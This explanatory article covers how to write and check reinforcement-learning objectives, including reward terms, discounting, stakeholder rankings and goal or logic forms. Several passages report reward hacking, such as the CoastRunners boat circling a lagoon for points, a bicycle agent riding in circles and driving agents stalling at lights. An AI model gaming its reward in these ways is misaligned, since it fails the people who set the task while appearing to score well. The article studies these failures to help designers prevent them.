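# How to Specify and Validate Reward Functions and Discount Rates

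## Rewards, returns and what an aligned objective is

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from experience how to collect as much as possible of a numerical score, the reward. Engineers have used it to play Go and poker, cool data centres and fine-tune language models. People write the rule that produces the score, and the agent learns to maximise that score even if the rule contains mistakes. Textbooks devote little space to writing this rule. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) counted four paragraphs in the field's standard text, by Sutton and Barto, on how to write it when the designer has no ready-made measure of performance.

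### The basic terms

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for a self-driving car, roughly, where everything is and how fast it is moving) and picks an action, such as braking. The environment then moves to a new state, and the reward function assigns that step a number. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, π. The full sequence of states and actions in a run is a trajectory, τ.

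The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards possibly counting for less:

G(τ) = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₙ

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, n is the number of steps, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. Every reward counts in full when γ = 1, and only the first counts when γ = 0. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead. The examples below use γ = 1 unless stated otherwise, as is usual for tasks that end.

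Most tasks involve chance, so the same policy can produce different trajectories. A policy's score is therefore its expected return, J(π), which is the average of G(τ) over all the trajectories the policy might produce, weighted by probability. This average depends on more than the reward function. For example, it changes if more drives begin in rush hour, or if an episode ends at the first collision instead of continuing. "Objective" here therefore means the reward function, discount factor, time-step length, start states and termination rules together. Control engineers minimise a cost and economists speak of utility, but the mathematics is similar enough that most advice about reward functions also applies to costs and utilities.

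Even experts can get the difference between reward and return wrong. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked RL practitioners to write reward functions for a simulated agent that must keep finding food and water. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, report that 83% of them set the rewards by ordering the states from best to worst. One participant assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 to being both, and values in between to the other states. This scheme ranks individual moments, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over thousands of them. Of the experts, 53% submitted reward functions whose best policies did poorly when food and water were 15 steps apart.

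### An objective ranks policies before anyone trains an agent

Once the environment and the objective are fixed, every possible policy has an expected return, whether or not an algorithm ever finds that policy. Policies can be ranked by this return, and changing the reward function may change the ranking. Learning "is not a consideration" here, as Knox puts it, because a learning algorithm searches for policies near the top of the ranking but does not affect their order.

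It follows that one can judge an objective with a pencil. Write down two trajectories, add up the rewards, and see which comes out ahead. Common practice runs the other way: train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the reward, train again. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, object that this costs a great deal of computing and tends to produce a reward function that suits one algorithm or one version of the environment. It also muddles the diagnosis. When a trained agent behaves badly, the designer cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether the objective was wrong or the search failed. Adding up returns by hand isolates the objective. (It tells the designer nothing about whether an algorithm can learn from that objective in reasonable time, which is a separate worry.)

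Knox's gridworld illustrates this simply. An agent moves across a grid one cell at a time until it reaches a goal cell, where the episode ends. The designer wants it to arrive in as few steps as possible, on average. Three reward functions look like reasonable ways to specify that objective. The table gives their returns for an agent that starts four cells from the goal and either walks straight there or spends ten steps moving back and forth.

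| Reward per step | What the return counts | Straight to the goal (4 steps) | Ten steps forward and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 until the goal | Time taken, with a minus sign | −4 | −10, not yet arrived |
| +1 for a step towards the goal, 0 otherwise | Steps towards the goal | 4 | 5, not yet arrived |
| 0 for a step towards the goal, −1 otherwise | Other steps, with a minus sign | 0 | −5, not yet arrived |

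With a reward of −1 per step, the return is the negative of the time taken, so maximising expected return is the same as minimising average time.

The +1 version shows the agent at every step whether it is getting closer, which seems more helpful, but it also lets the agent collect reward forever by repeatedly backing away and approaching again. After ten steps of this, the agent has already collected more reward than the straight route gives. Arriving would end the reward, so the best policy is never to arrive. A discount factor of 0.99 would not fix this, because moving back and forth forever would still have a return of about 50, against 3.9 for the straight route.

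The third version is the second with 1 subtracted from every step. Subtracting a constant is harmless when all trajectories have the same length. Here the lengths differ, so the subtraction penalizes time, which is enough to send the agent straight to the goal. Knox still counts this version as misaligned, and asks what happens if someone moves the goal, or if the designer was wrong about which moves lead to it. The objective also misranks some trajectories below the best one. Suppose that a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Two steps in the wrong direction lose 2 points and delay arrival by four steps, since the agent has to retrace them. Three bumps into a wall lose 3 points and delay arrival by three steps. The designer cares about time and so would prefer the bumps, but the objective ranks them lower.

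Muslimani and colleagues think that mistakes in ranking the policies below the best one matter when an agent learns while deployed, because its performance over its whole lifetime then counts, including under the mediocre policies it passes through. Few agents reach the best policy in any case.

### Aligned with whom, and about what

The gridworld is easy because its designer wants only one thing, but driving is harder. Muslimani and colleagues give an example with three drives, which they credit to a 2024 paper by Knox and MacGlashan. In *success*, the car reaches its destination safely. In *idle*, it stays parked. In *crash*, it drives well until it collides with something. Nearly anyone with a stake in the matter would rank success first, idle second and crash last. An objective that gives these drives returns of 10, 0 and −50, respectively, produces the same ranking.

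That agreement covers only outcomes that are certain, and no driving policy can guarantee its outcome. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes the tenth has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this objective ranks it above leaving the car parked, which few passengers would accept. The definition of alignment therefore has to cover risk. An objective is aligned with a stakeholder if it ranks trajectories, and gambles over trajectories, as the stakeholder does. Comparisons hold the start states fixed, since a short trip will beat a long one for reasons unrelated to the quality of the driving. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) uses a weaker definition, calling a reward function human-aligned if it adheres to a given ordering over trajectories. Returns of 10, 0 and −50 would meet that definition if it were applied to the three drives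 alone.

An objective has to be aligned with somebody. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and local residents among those with an interest in how a car drives, and they will not all weigh a minute saved against a near miss in the same way. The definition includes no rule for settling their differences, so someone has to decide whose ranking counts before an objective can be aligned with it.

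It also presumes that the person has a ranking that a reward function can represent. Bowling and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions for this in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, and *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates them. A reward function that depends only on the current step can represent a preference over policies if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical axioms of expected utility. The fifth, Temporal γ-indifference, links how delay affects the preference to the discount factor. Some people's preferences violate even the classical four, one of which requires that a person can compare any two options, and another that no outcome be so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs every ordinary gain. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore concludes that rewards cannot express goals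 whose parts are incomparable or share no common measure.

A person can coherently hold that no amount of saved time justifies any added risk of a death, and many people would agree. Yet any finite penalty for a fatal crash implies that some number of saved minutes would make up for a small risk of one. No reward function is therefore strictly aligned with this person's preferences, though a very large penalty may come close enough in practice.

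### Misspecification and misaligned behaviour

The best-known case of an objective with the wrong ranking is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, but the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way up the track. This is the same problem as the gridworld's +1 reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) classifies the target points as a shaping reward, which is extra reward meant to help the agent learn, but here it changed the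 best policy.

Anyone who had thought to compare the points for an hour in the lagoon with the points for a finished race would have spotted the flaw without training an agent. But comparing trajectories by hand covers only the ones people think of, and a good optimiser will find others.

The boat race involved two distinct problems. Misspecification is a mismatch between the written objective and what the stakeholder wants, and it exists before training starts. Misaligned behaviour is something a trained agent does. Either can occur without the other. A weaker algorithm might never have found the lagoon, and its boat might have followed the course under the same faulty score. Krakovna and colleagues point out that stronger algorithms are more likely to find such intricate solutions, so correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve. Good behaviour from an earlier agent therefore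 does not show that the reward is correctly specified.

Conversely, an agent with a good reward of −1 per step may wander because its training was too short or because it picked up a habit that merely coincided with reward during training. Safety researchers call the part of alignment that concerns the objective "outer alignment", and better-written objectives address only that part. Knox, unable to find a precise definition, defines it as alignment of the problem given to the optimiser, regardless of whether the resulting solution is aligned.

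### What "legible" and "checkable" demand

An objective is legible if a stakeholder can say what behaviour it favours. Knox advises aiming for a return with a plain-language meaning. If the reward is −1 per step, the return is the negative of the time taken to reach the goal. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning. A regulator or a cyclist can debate such quantities. A reward function published in 2017 with the CARLA driving simulator, which Knox reproduces, is harder to interpret. It adds the change in distance along the route to 0.05 times the change in speed, subtracts two millionths of the change in collision damage and twice the change in overlap with the pavement, and includes one further term. The total doesn't measure time, money or risk, so it is hard to say what happened on a drive that scored 300.

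A legible objective can still be wrong. For example, "the number of steps towards the goal" is a flawed objective, but a reader can see what is wrong with it because it is legible.

An objective is checkable if people can make claims about it that a test could show to be false. "This reward encourages safe driving" is too vague to test, but "This objective ranks a parked car above a drive that ends in a collision" can be tested by computing the two returns and comparing them. An objective can be checkable without being easy to understand. For example, nobody can read the weights of a neural network that outputs rewards, but people can still test specific claims about it because it will score any trajectory they give it. Conversely, if the designers never state when an episode ends, readers cannot compute the return, however clear the reward function is.

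### Where the guidelines come from

Most of the advice on writing objectives in this way comes from W. Bradley Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and various co-authors. In a 2021 paper, they proposed eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on RL for autonomous driving. Booth and colleagues later ran experiments and surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

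Knox and MacGlashan then wrote "How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives" for *Finding the Frame* (2024), a Reinforcement Learning Conference workshop on the field's conceptual assumptions. According to Muslimani and colleagues, the paper describes methods for detecting misalignment and outlines its common causes, and its tests have yes-or-no results. Muslimani and colleagues developed a score for the degree of agreement.

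Knox's slides cover much of the same ground and acknowledge that "There are no best practices! (Well, not yet.)" They sketch a process in which the designer chooses the simplest set of outcomes that separates success from failure, combines them in a formula with adjustable weights (preferably a plain weighted sum), and tunes the weights until the formula ranks gambles as the stakeholder does. The designer then evaluates the result, going back a step whenever a problem turns up.

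Two papers from 2026 turn parts of the sketch into procedures. Shi and Knox formalise the choice of terms and the fitting of weights. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use language models to propose the terms, then learn the weights from comparisons between imagined trajectories, without running a policy in the environment. Knox is an author on every work in this line of research, so outsiders have tested the guidelines less than the number of papers might suggest.

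## Choosing which outcomes to reward

Of the three gridworld rewards, only −1 per step scores the outcome the designer cares about. The other two score moves that should lead to it. The standard textbooks on artificial intelligence and on RL both advise against scoring the moves, and Knox condenses their advice into a rule: "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

Published driving rewards often break this rule. Knox and colleagues found terms that penalise changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead, and straying from the centre of the lane. Careful drivers usually avoid these things, but sometimes they should do them. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian ahead is behaving erratically. The developers of one racing agent acknowledged that it missed the best line partly because their reward kept it near the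 middle of the track.

Outcomes can conflict too. A penalty for fuel use discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues argue that, with the right weights, the collision penalty is so much larger than the fuel penalty that fuel will almost never affect the choice. When it does, the stakeholder would agree with the trade-off. No weight makes a reward for lane-centring safe in this way, because nobody wants a centred car for its own sake, and an optimiser can keep the car better centred by sacrificing outcomes that people do want.

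### Returns that read as plain quantities

Knox suggests finding a per-step version of each outcome that sums to its value for the whole trajectory, so that the return has a plain meaning. For trip time, the per-step value is the length of the step. Peak acceleration is harder because it is a maximum rather than a sum. A designer can penalize any rise above the drive's previous peak at each step, but the state then has to include that peak.

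A simple quantity can still be the wrong one to reward. Suppose a driving reward measures progress, giving each step the fraction of the route it covers, so that a completed trip scores 1. Knox and colleagues compare a policy that always stops exactly halfway with one that completes half of its trips and never starts the rest. Both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use a taxi service that cancels half the time than one that always abandons them halfway. How bad it is to be left halfway also depends on the errand, since a passenger going to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or just want a snack.

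Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, built a driving reward around this same quantity. The agent can collect at most 100 points, one for each percent of the route. The reward for a step is

r = (percent of route covered) × (penalty factors) − T

Each penalty factor is 1 unless the car commits a lesser fault such as speeding, which reduces it. A collision ends the episode, so the agent earns no reward for the rest of the route, and T subtracts one more point. Jaeger and colleagues compared this reward with the one from Roach, an earlier driving agent, which adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and heading set by hand-written driving rules. They trained agents on each reward with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, in the CARLA simulator. The table gives average driving scores, calculated by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by penalties for infractions.

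| Reward | 256 samples per update | 1,024 samples per update |
|---|---|---|
| Roach: match a desired speed, position and heading | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL: complete the route | 21 | 38 |

At the usual setting of 256 samples, the detailed hints helped, as earlier researchers had found. At 1,024 the result reversed. The Roach agent learned to stay put on many routes, where it collected the position and heading rewards and gave up the speed reward. The simpler reward also let Jaeger and colleagues train with 300 million samples, about 30 times more than earlier work, and the score rose to 64. (A rule-based planner with extra information about the test scenarios scored 73.)

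This is decent evidence that an outcome-based reward can be practical, but it isn't a clean test of the rule, because the two rewards also differ in how they combine their terms and the driving score closely resembles CaRL's own reward. Jaeger and colleagues tried only PPO, and they suspect that the simple reward would be harder to optimize with algorithms based on Q-learning, which learn from more local signals.

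CaRL's return is readable, but that does not make it aligned. Before discounting, a car that drives half the route and then crashes scores 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the crash penalty small so that an agent early in training would not learn to avoid driving. This helps the agent learn, but it also means the objective ranks crashing halfway through the route above staying parked, which almost no passenger would accept.

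### From a task description to measurable variables

Shi and Knox propose a procedure for people who are not RL experts to find the terms. The designer lists every objective of the task and asks why each one is important. The designer adds the answers to the list and asks the same question about them, until only fundamental objectives remain, which matter in themselves. The designer then finds at least one measurable outcome variable for each fundamental objective. The table combines Shi and Knox's examples.

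| Initial objectives | Fundamental objectives | Outcome variables |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic, avoid construction | Minimise time | Trip duration in seconds |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Minimise cost | Trip cost in dollars |
| Drive safely, drive smoothly | Minimise collisions, minimise passenger discomfort | Peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), passenger satisfaction |

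This questioning keeps the reward tied to outcomes. Avoiding construction is a way to save time, but it would waste time on a day when the roadworks were empty and the detour was jammed. A reward for short travel times works whether or not the detour is faster.

Shi and Knox tell the designer to stop when the fundamental objectives "satisfactorily cover" the task, which leaves much to judgement. Even minimising time is not a final objective, since people want to save time for the sake of something else. Designers who stop asking why an objective matters too early will reward methods, but asking for too long leads to "maximise happiness", which they cannot measure.

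Objectives can be difficult to measure. Shi and Knox say a set of variables captures an objective if some calculation on their measurements approximates the objective well enough. The natural way to measure passenger satisfaction is a rating at the end of the ride, but Knox and colleagues warn that such surveys are biased and may be too disruptive to run on every trip. They suggest looking at what passengers do later, such as whether they use the service again. When no proxy exists, Shi and Knox advise splitting the objective into more concrete parts.

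People have to spend time on all this for every new task. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) argues that RL will not work in the real world if someone has to define a reward function for each new environment before an agent can enter it. A structured procedure reduces the time needed but doesn't eliminate it.

### Finding the cheapest set of terms

The list of candidate variables is usually too long for a reward function. Each variable costs something to measure, and many overlap. Shi and Knox therefore draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it affects, and assign every variable a cost. The designer marks the variables that the reward must account for. A set *covers* a variable if it includes that variable, or if the variable has causes on the graph and the set covers all of them. The aim is to find the lowest-cost set that covers all the marked variables.

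Suppose that a and b both cause c, that the designer has marked only c, and that measuring a, b and c costs 2, 3 and 7 respectively. Choosing {a, b} is better than choosing {c} because it covers c through its causes and costs 5 instead of 7. Choosing only a would cost 2, but it would leave b, and therefore c, uncovered. If c cost 4, measuring it directly would be the better choice.

With three variables one can check every possible set, but each added variable doubles the number of sets. Shi and Knox avoid this search by treating the graph as a network of pipes. Each variable is a pipe whose capacity equals the variable's cost, and the connections between pipes have unlimited capacity. Water enters at the variables that have no causes, follows the arrows, and drains out at the marked variables. A set of variables is a cover exactly when blocking their pipes stops all the water.

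To see why, suppose one path stays open. Its first variable has no causes and is not in the set, so it is uncovered. Each later variable on the path, including the marked variable at the end, is also outside the set and has an uncovered cause, so it is uncovered too. Now suppose every path is blocked. If a marked variable is not in the set, every path into each of its causes must be blocked. Repeating the argument for those causes shows that the set covers them all, and so covers the marked variable.

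The max-flow min-cut theorem states that the largest flow the pipes can carry equals the smallest total capacity that must be blocked to stop all flow. In the example, at most 2 units can pass through a and 3 through b, and c has room for all 5, so the largest flow is 5, which equals the total capacity of {a, b}. Standard algorithms find such a flow and blockage in time polynomial in the size of the graph.

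Designers often won't know all the costs and arrows. Shi and Knox suggest that they then start from a plausible set and, if it exceeds the budget, swap expensive variables for cheaper causes. This shortcut can miss the cheapest set because it can count a shared cause twice.

### The trouble with rewarding causes

The proof guarantees a minimum-cost cover but does not show that a cover makes a good reward, and Shi and Knox report no experiment testing whether it does.

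Let c be collisions, a speeding and b tailgating. The cheapest cover then scores the car on its speed and following distance, so the method rewards means of avoiding collisions instead of the outcome itself. Shi and Knox criticise shaping rewards for building in people's ideas of how to do a task, so this part of their paper conflicts with their argument.

A weighted sum of penalties on causes may also be unable to replace a penalty on their effect. Suppose, to simplify, that speeding and tailgating cause collisions only in combination. The reward function should then penalize the combination heavily but neither behavior alone. A weighted sum can't do this because it adds the separate penalties, so any weights that penalize the combination also penalize at least one of the behaviors when it occurs alone and is harmless.

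Feedback loops can produce stranger results. Shi and Knox note that trip time and collisions affect each other, and they break the loop by keeping the arrow that starts from whichever variable can be measured first, which they take to be trip time. On a graph with only these two variables, trip time covers collisions however hard each is to include, so the easiest reward to build has a term for short trips and none for crashing. A realistic graph would give collisions other causes, and the cover would have to include either those causes or collisions themselves. Still, the answer depends heavily on the graph including every arrow, and a strong optimiser may well find a cause that is missing from it.

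One possible defence is that Shi and Knox count quality as part of a variable's cost, so a designer can assign a high cost to a poor stand-in. This works if the designer already knows which stand-ins are poor, but then the designer is making the judgement that the algorithm was supposed to make. Causes make most sense as reward terms when the outcome can't be observed during training, which is one of the uses Shi and Knox propose for them. If the outcome can be measured, it is usually safer to reward it directly, despite its cost of 7.

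Their own proxy for collisions, peak acceleration or jerk, penalises emergency braking, which produces a high peak but can prevent a crash. The proxy can also miss crashes. A 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian loses only about a twentieth of its speed, and its peak deceleration may be lower than if it had braked in time. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar conflict in two published driving rewards, which penalise hard braking to improve comfort.

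The damage from a real collision is very hard to calculate. Counting collisions is easier, but a plain count gives a scraped bumper the same penalty as a pedestrian's death. Abouelazm and colleagues cite one published reward that sets the penalty in proportion to v² + 0.5, where v is the speed at impact in metres per second. The penalty is 67 times as large for a collision at 10 m/s as for one at 1 m/s. The formula doesn't account for who was hit, but it uses only speed, which a car can measure.

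### Missing terms

If a reward function leaves out an outcome, the agent is indifferent to it. An agent whose reward omits passenger discomfort will accept any amount of it to save a second. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that counts progress and ignores the passengers' experience, which may produce violent acceleration and braking. Abouelazm and colleagues found that nine of the publications they reviewed had no comfort term, and that driving rewards consistently ignore fuel use and other economic costs.

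CaRL's reward function has no term for time. Jaeger and colleagues explain that most RL algorithms already encode urgency through the discount factor. The agent may hurry, but a reader cannot tell from the reward function alone how much risk it would accept to arrive a minute sooner, because that trade-off depends on the discount factor.

Official metrics also omit important outcomes. California requires companies that test autonomous cars to report the miles driven per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. This metric covers only distance and the number of disengagements, whereas Knox and colleagues list eight kinds of attribute that matter in driving, including fuel, wear, obeying the law and effects on people outside the car.

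Nobody can list every outcome that matters, so a sensible test for adding a term is whether leaving it out would change a ranking that some stakeholder cares about. Designers could instead penalise the agent for any large effect on its surroundings, which would cover harms that nobody thought to list. Knox and colleagues caution that this shares some of the problems of reward shaping. A driving agent has to affect its surroundings to be useful, and a general penalty does not distinguish harmful effects from others.

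### Redundant terms

Two terms are redundant when they measure the same outcome. Suppose one term subtracts the cost of all the damage in a collision and another subtracts the cost of repairing the agent's car. The agent then counts damage to its own car twice, so it would do up to $10,000 of damage to other people's property to avoid $5,000 of damage to its own car.

Neither term can be dropped entirely, because only the collision term covers injuries and other people's property, and only the repair term covers wear from rough driving. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision term into harm to people and animals, harm to external objects, and damage to the car, then dropping the last part. Double counting is harmless if whoever sets the weights allows for it, but a reader then has to add up several terms to find the total penalty for a dented door.

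Shi and Knox present their cover as a cure for redundancy. It does remove many overlapping variables, but it can still select both collisions and repair costs. Suppose that collisions and wear both cause repair costs, and that the designer marks collisions and repair costs as variables to account for. Collisions have no causes on the graph, so the set must include them. To cover repair costs, it must also include either wear or repair costs themselves. If an invoice is cheaper to obtain than a measurement of wear, the cheapest cover is collisions plus repair costs, and collision damage counts twice.

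### Gameable proxies

A proxy is gameable if the agent can raise it without achieving the outcome it stands for. Many driving rewards use speed or distance travelled as a proxy for progress, and Abouelazm and colleagues note that a car can collect such rewards while driving away from its destination. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 bicycle-riding agent, which earned reward for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles without reaching it.

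Roach's reward had a subtler loophole because it treated a speed of zero as ideal at a red light, and lights in CARLA are red for much longer than they are green. Some agents learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red one. Many of them eventually stopped doing this, but even the final policy slowed down when it approached a green light. CaRL closes this kind of loophole by capping the total reward at 100 points, after which the agent can't earn more by waiting or circling.

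As another remedy, Shi and Knox propose using several proxies, chosen so that an agent can game all of them at once only by doing roughly what people want. But an agent rewarded with a weighted sum of the proxies doesn't have to game them all. It can do well on two and badly on a third, as the Roach agent did when it stayed put. Extra proxies therefore help only if they are weighted so that the agent loses more return by failing on any one than it gains on the others, and each added proxy makes the return harder to interpret.

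### Adding the terms up

After choosing the terms, the designer has to combine them, and Knox wants designers who choose a weighted sum to "stubbornly try to make it work". In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. If the objective subtracts 2 points for each minute of delay and 4 for each dollar spent, a minute of delay counts the same as 50 cents, and anyone can dispute that figure without knowing how the agent learns. Shi and Knox add that the methods for fitting weights to people's choices depend on this form.

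Abouelazm and colleagues object to adding terms without weights because it gives safety and comfort equal standing, while driving involves priorities. People who tune weights by hand have no good guide to the right balance, and the best weights may change with the situation. Abouelazm and colleagues look instead to schemes that rank the objectives by importance, which avoid weights but need other rules to handle conflicts and ties.

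Knox and colleagues raise a different problem. If success means reaching the destination without a collision, a sum of separate scores for the two conditions will give partial credit for meeting only one. A weighted sum can avoid this by using a single variable that equals 1 for arriving without a collision and 0 otherwise. Defining the variable this way keeps the sum simple, and people can still describe the variable in words. Shi and Knox note more generally that the variables themselves can absorb nonlinear relationships.

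CaRL instead multiplies the reward for progress by penalty factors. A factor of 0.5 for speeding halves the reward for any progress the car makes while speeding, so the car loses more reward when it is covering more ground. The same factor has no effect on a stationary car, because it earns no reward for progress. CaRL deals with this by letting some penalties last for several steps, which makes it harder to work out how much reward any one fault takes away.

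### Money as the unit

Weights are hard to choose partly because the terms come in different units. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. The return of a drive would then be the change in expected net profit across everyone it affects. Outcomes such as a late arrival would be converted to money at the price people would pay to avoid them.

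Some of the conversions already exist. Government agencies use a "value of statistical life" to weigh small reductions in the risk of death against their cost, and in 2020 the US Department of Transportation set it at $11.6 million. At that rate, removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. If passengers value their time at $20 an hour, a minute is worth about 33 cents, so the objective would favor saving a minute whenever the added risk of death is below about 1 in 35 million. Any finite crash penalty implies a tradeoff like this, though many people will dislike seeing it written down. Expressing it in dollars lets people compare it with the values their governments already use.

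The conversion is harder for other outcomes. Knox and colleagues note that the penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, hours lost in court and possibly time in prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another. Those penalties also leave out the harm to other people. An objective based on each person's willingness to pay would protect rich people more, because they can pay more than poor people to avoid the same harm. A policy of using a single national figure for everyone avoids this problem.

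Adding up profit across stakeholders also determines whose interests count and by how much, which the definition of alignment leaves open. A dollar gained by the manufacturer offsets a dollar's worth of harm to a cyclist, even if the cyclist receives none of the money. Someone who rejects that trade can put a higher price on harm to people outside the car, but doing so reintroduces a weight. Rewards in currency are common for stock trading and tax collection, where money is the outcome itself, but Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had used a currency reward as the objective for a self-driving car.

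## Forms an objective can be written in and who can read them

Every objective so far has been a rule that gives a number for each step. Designers can also write an objective as a goal, a reward machine or a formula of temporal logic, and many people expect outsiders to find these forms easier to read. For example, a robot's owner might say, "Deliver the parcel to the office, and never enter the kitchen."

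### One task in four forms

A *goal* is a list of facts that must be true when the robot finishes, and a planner looks for the shortest sequence of actions that makes them true. "The parcel is in the office" is easy to write as a goal. The rule against entering the kitchen is harder, because the robot ends up in the same place whether it cuts through the kitchen or goes round it. The designer has to add a fact such as "the robot has not entered the kitchen", which becomes false on the first visit and stays false.

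The task can be written as a *numeric reward* of 1 for putting the parcel down in the office and 0 for every other step, with the episode ending on delivery or on entering the kitchen. The expected return is then the probability of delivering the parcel without entering the kitchen.

A *reward machine* breaks the task into stages and attaches rewards to the moves between them. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, define it as an automaton, which is a diagram with a finite number of states. At each step it takes in the events that have just happened, outputs the reward function for that step and moves to its next state. The parcel task needs only a small one:

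| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching | Robot picks up the parcel | Carrying | 0 |
| Carrying | Robot puts the parcel down in the office | Done | 1 |
| Fetching or carrying | Robot enters the kitchen | Failed | 0 |

After any other event the stage stays the same and the reward is 0.

*Temporal logic* adds words such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not":

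Eventually (parcel in office) and Always (not in kitchen)

Each run either satisfies the formula or fails it, and the agent maximises the probability of satisfying it. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use almost the same formula for a warehouse robot and consider it more intuitive and precise than a traditional reward function.

A formula that refers to a robot being in the kitchen can be short, but it relies on software to determine when the robot counts as being there. Camacho and colleagues call this software a labelling function. Someone who approves the formula may not know that the function doesn't count a robot that is only halfway through the doorway. Formulas also get longer when they have to trigger rewards. Camacho and colleagues' formula for fetching coffee and taking it to an office without stepping on any decorations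 needs a third clause only to stop the agent from collecting the reward twice.

The word "never" is a bigger problem. The formula gives a run 1 for success and 0 for anything else, so a robot that stays in its dock all day scores 0, the same as one that enters the kitchen. A policy that enters the kitchen on 60% of runs and delivers properly on the other 40% scores 0.4, so the formula ranks it above staying in the dock, which would probably surprise an owner who said "never".

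The numeric reward and the reward machine above share this flaw, but the designer can fix it in both by changing a number. Suppose entering the kitchen costs 10 points. A policy that enters the kitchen with probability p and otherwise delivers now scores (1 − p) − 10p, so it beats the dock only if p is below 1 in 11. The owner may find 1 in 11 far too high, but can see the number and object to it. A single formula cannot include such a number. Camacho and colleagues solve this by allowing a list of formulas with a reward attached to each, which reintroduces the weights.

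### What people without AI training could read and write

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested whether people find goals easier to use than rewards. After a three-person pilot, they recruited participants online for four studies. The two main studies had 15 people each, and 21 of those 30 had never taken an AI course. The tasks involved a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to carry a passenger and keep its battery charged. Each task had six or seven facts and four or five actions.

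In the writing studies, people watched a video of a robot and wrote an objective that would produce the same behaviour. They wrote goals by picking the facts to achieve, and rewards by filling in a table of points for taking an action while a fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. Rani and colleagues checked goals against the correct list of facts. To check rewards, they computed the best behaviour under each table and compared it with the video. In the prediction study, people saw a correct goal or reward table and chose which of three videos matched it.

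| Study | People | Answers per form | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, main study | 15 | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Writing, with videos that showed facts becoming false | 5 | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Writing, with points for facts alone, suitcase task only | 15 | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Predicting behaviour | 15 | 45 | 93% | 91% |

In the main writing study, most answers were wrong in both forms, and goals were wrong more often. A goal should describe the end state, but people often listed facts that were true only partway through. For example, they included "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot puts it down at the end, which made the goal impossible to achieve. The gap between the two forms closed in a version where the videos showed facts becoming false, but only five people took part in it.

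Rani and colleagues conclude from the third study that tying points to actions helped people write rewards. The numbers don't obviously support this, since people did better without actions (67%) than with them (47%), though on only one of the three tasks.

People still strongly preferred goals. In the main writing study, 87% found goals easier and 73% found them more intuitive. Rewards took 81% longer to write, and people rated the mental demand of writing them at 12.7 out of 20, against 9.4 for goals. The significance tests treat the 45 answers as independent, although each person gave three, so they overstate the precision of these differences. People also rated their own performance at 14.2 for goals and 10.2 for rewards. If a higher rating means more success, as seems likely from the prediction study, they felt more successful with goals, even though they got goals wrong more often.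 A stakeholder's sense that they understand an objective is therefore poor evidence that they do.

The prediction study is the most direct evidence on legibility. People without AI training could usually tell which behaviour a small reward table favoured, when guessing would have been right a third of the time. That is encouraging, but the test was easy. Everyone saw a correct table, so nobody had to notice a fault. The robots could not get stuck in loops and nothing happened by chance, so the test did not cover the agent that backs away from its goal forever or the gamble between a finished trip and a crash. Someone could pick the right video every time and still miss that the same table ranks a crash halfway through a trip above staying parked.

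A harder test would be to have people predict behaviour in situations they have not seen. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), for example, participants learn how two robots behave and then predict their actions in new grids. One of the robots is a taxi that is penalised for each action and for driving through mud.

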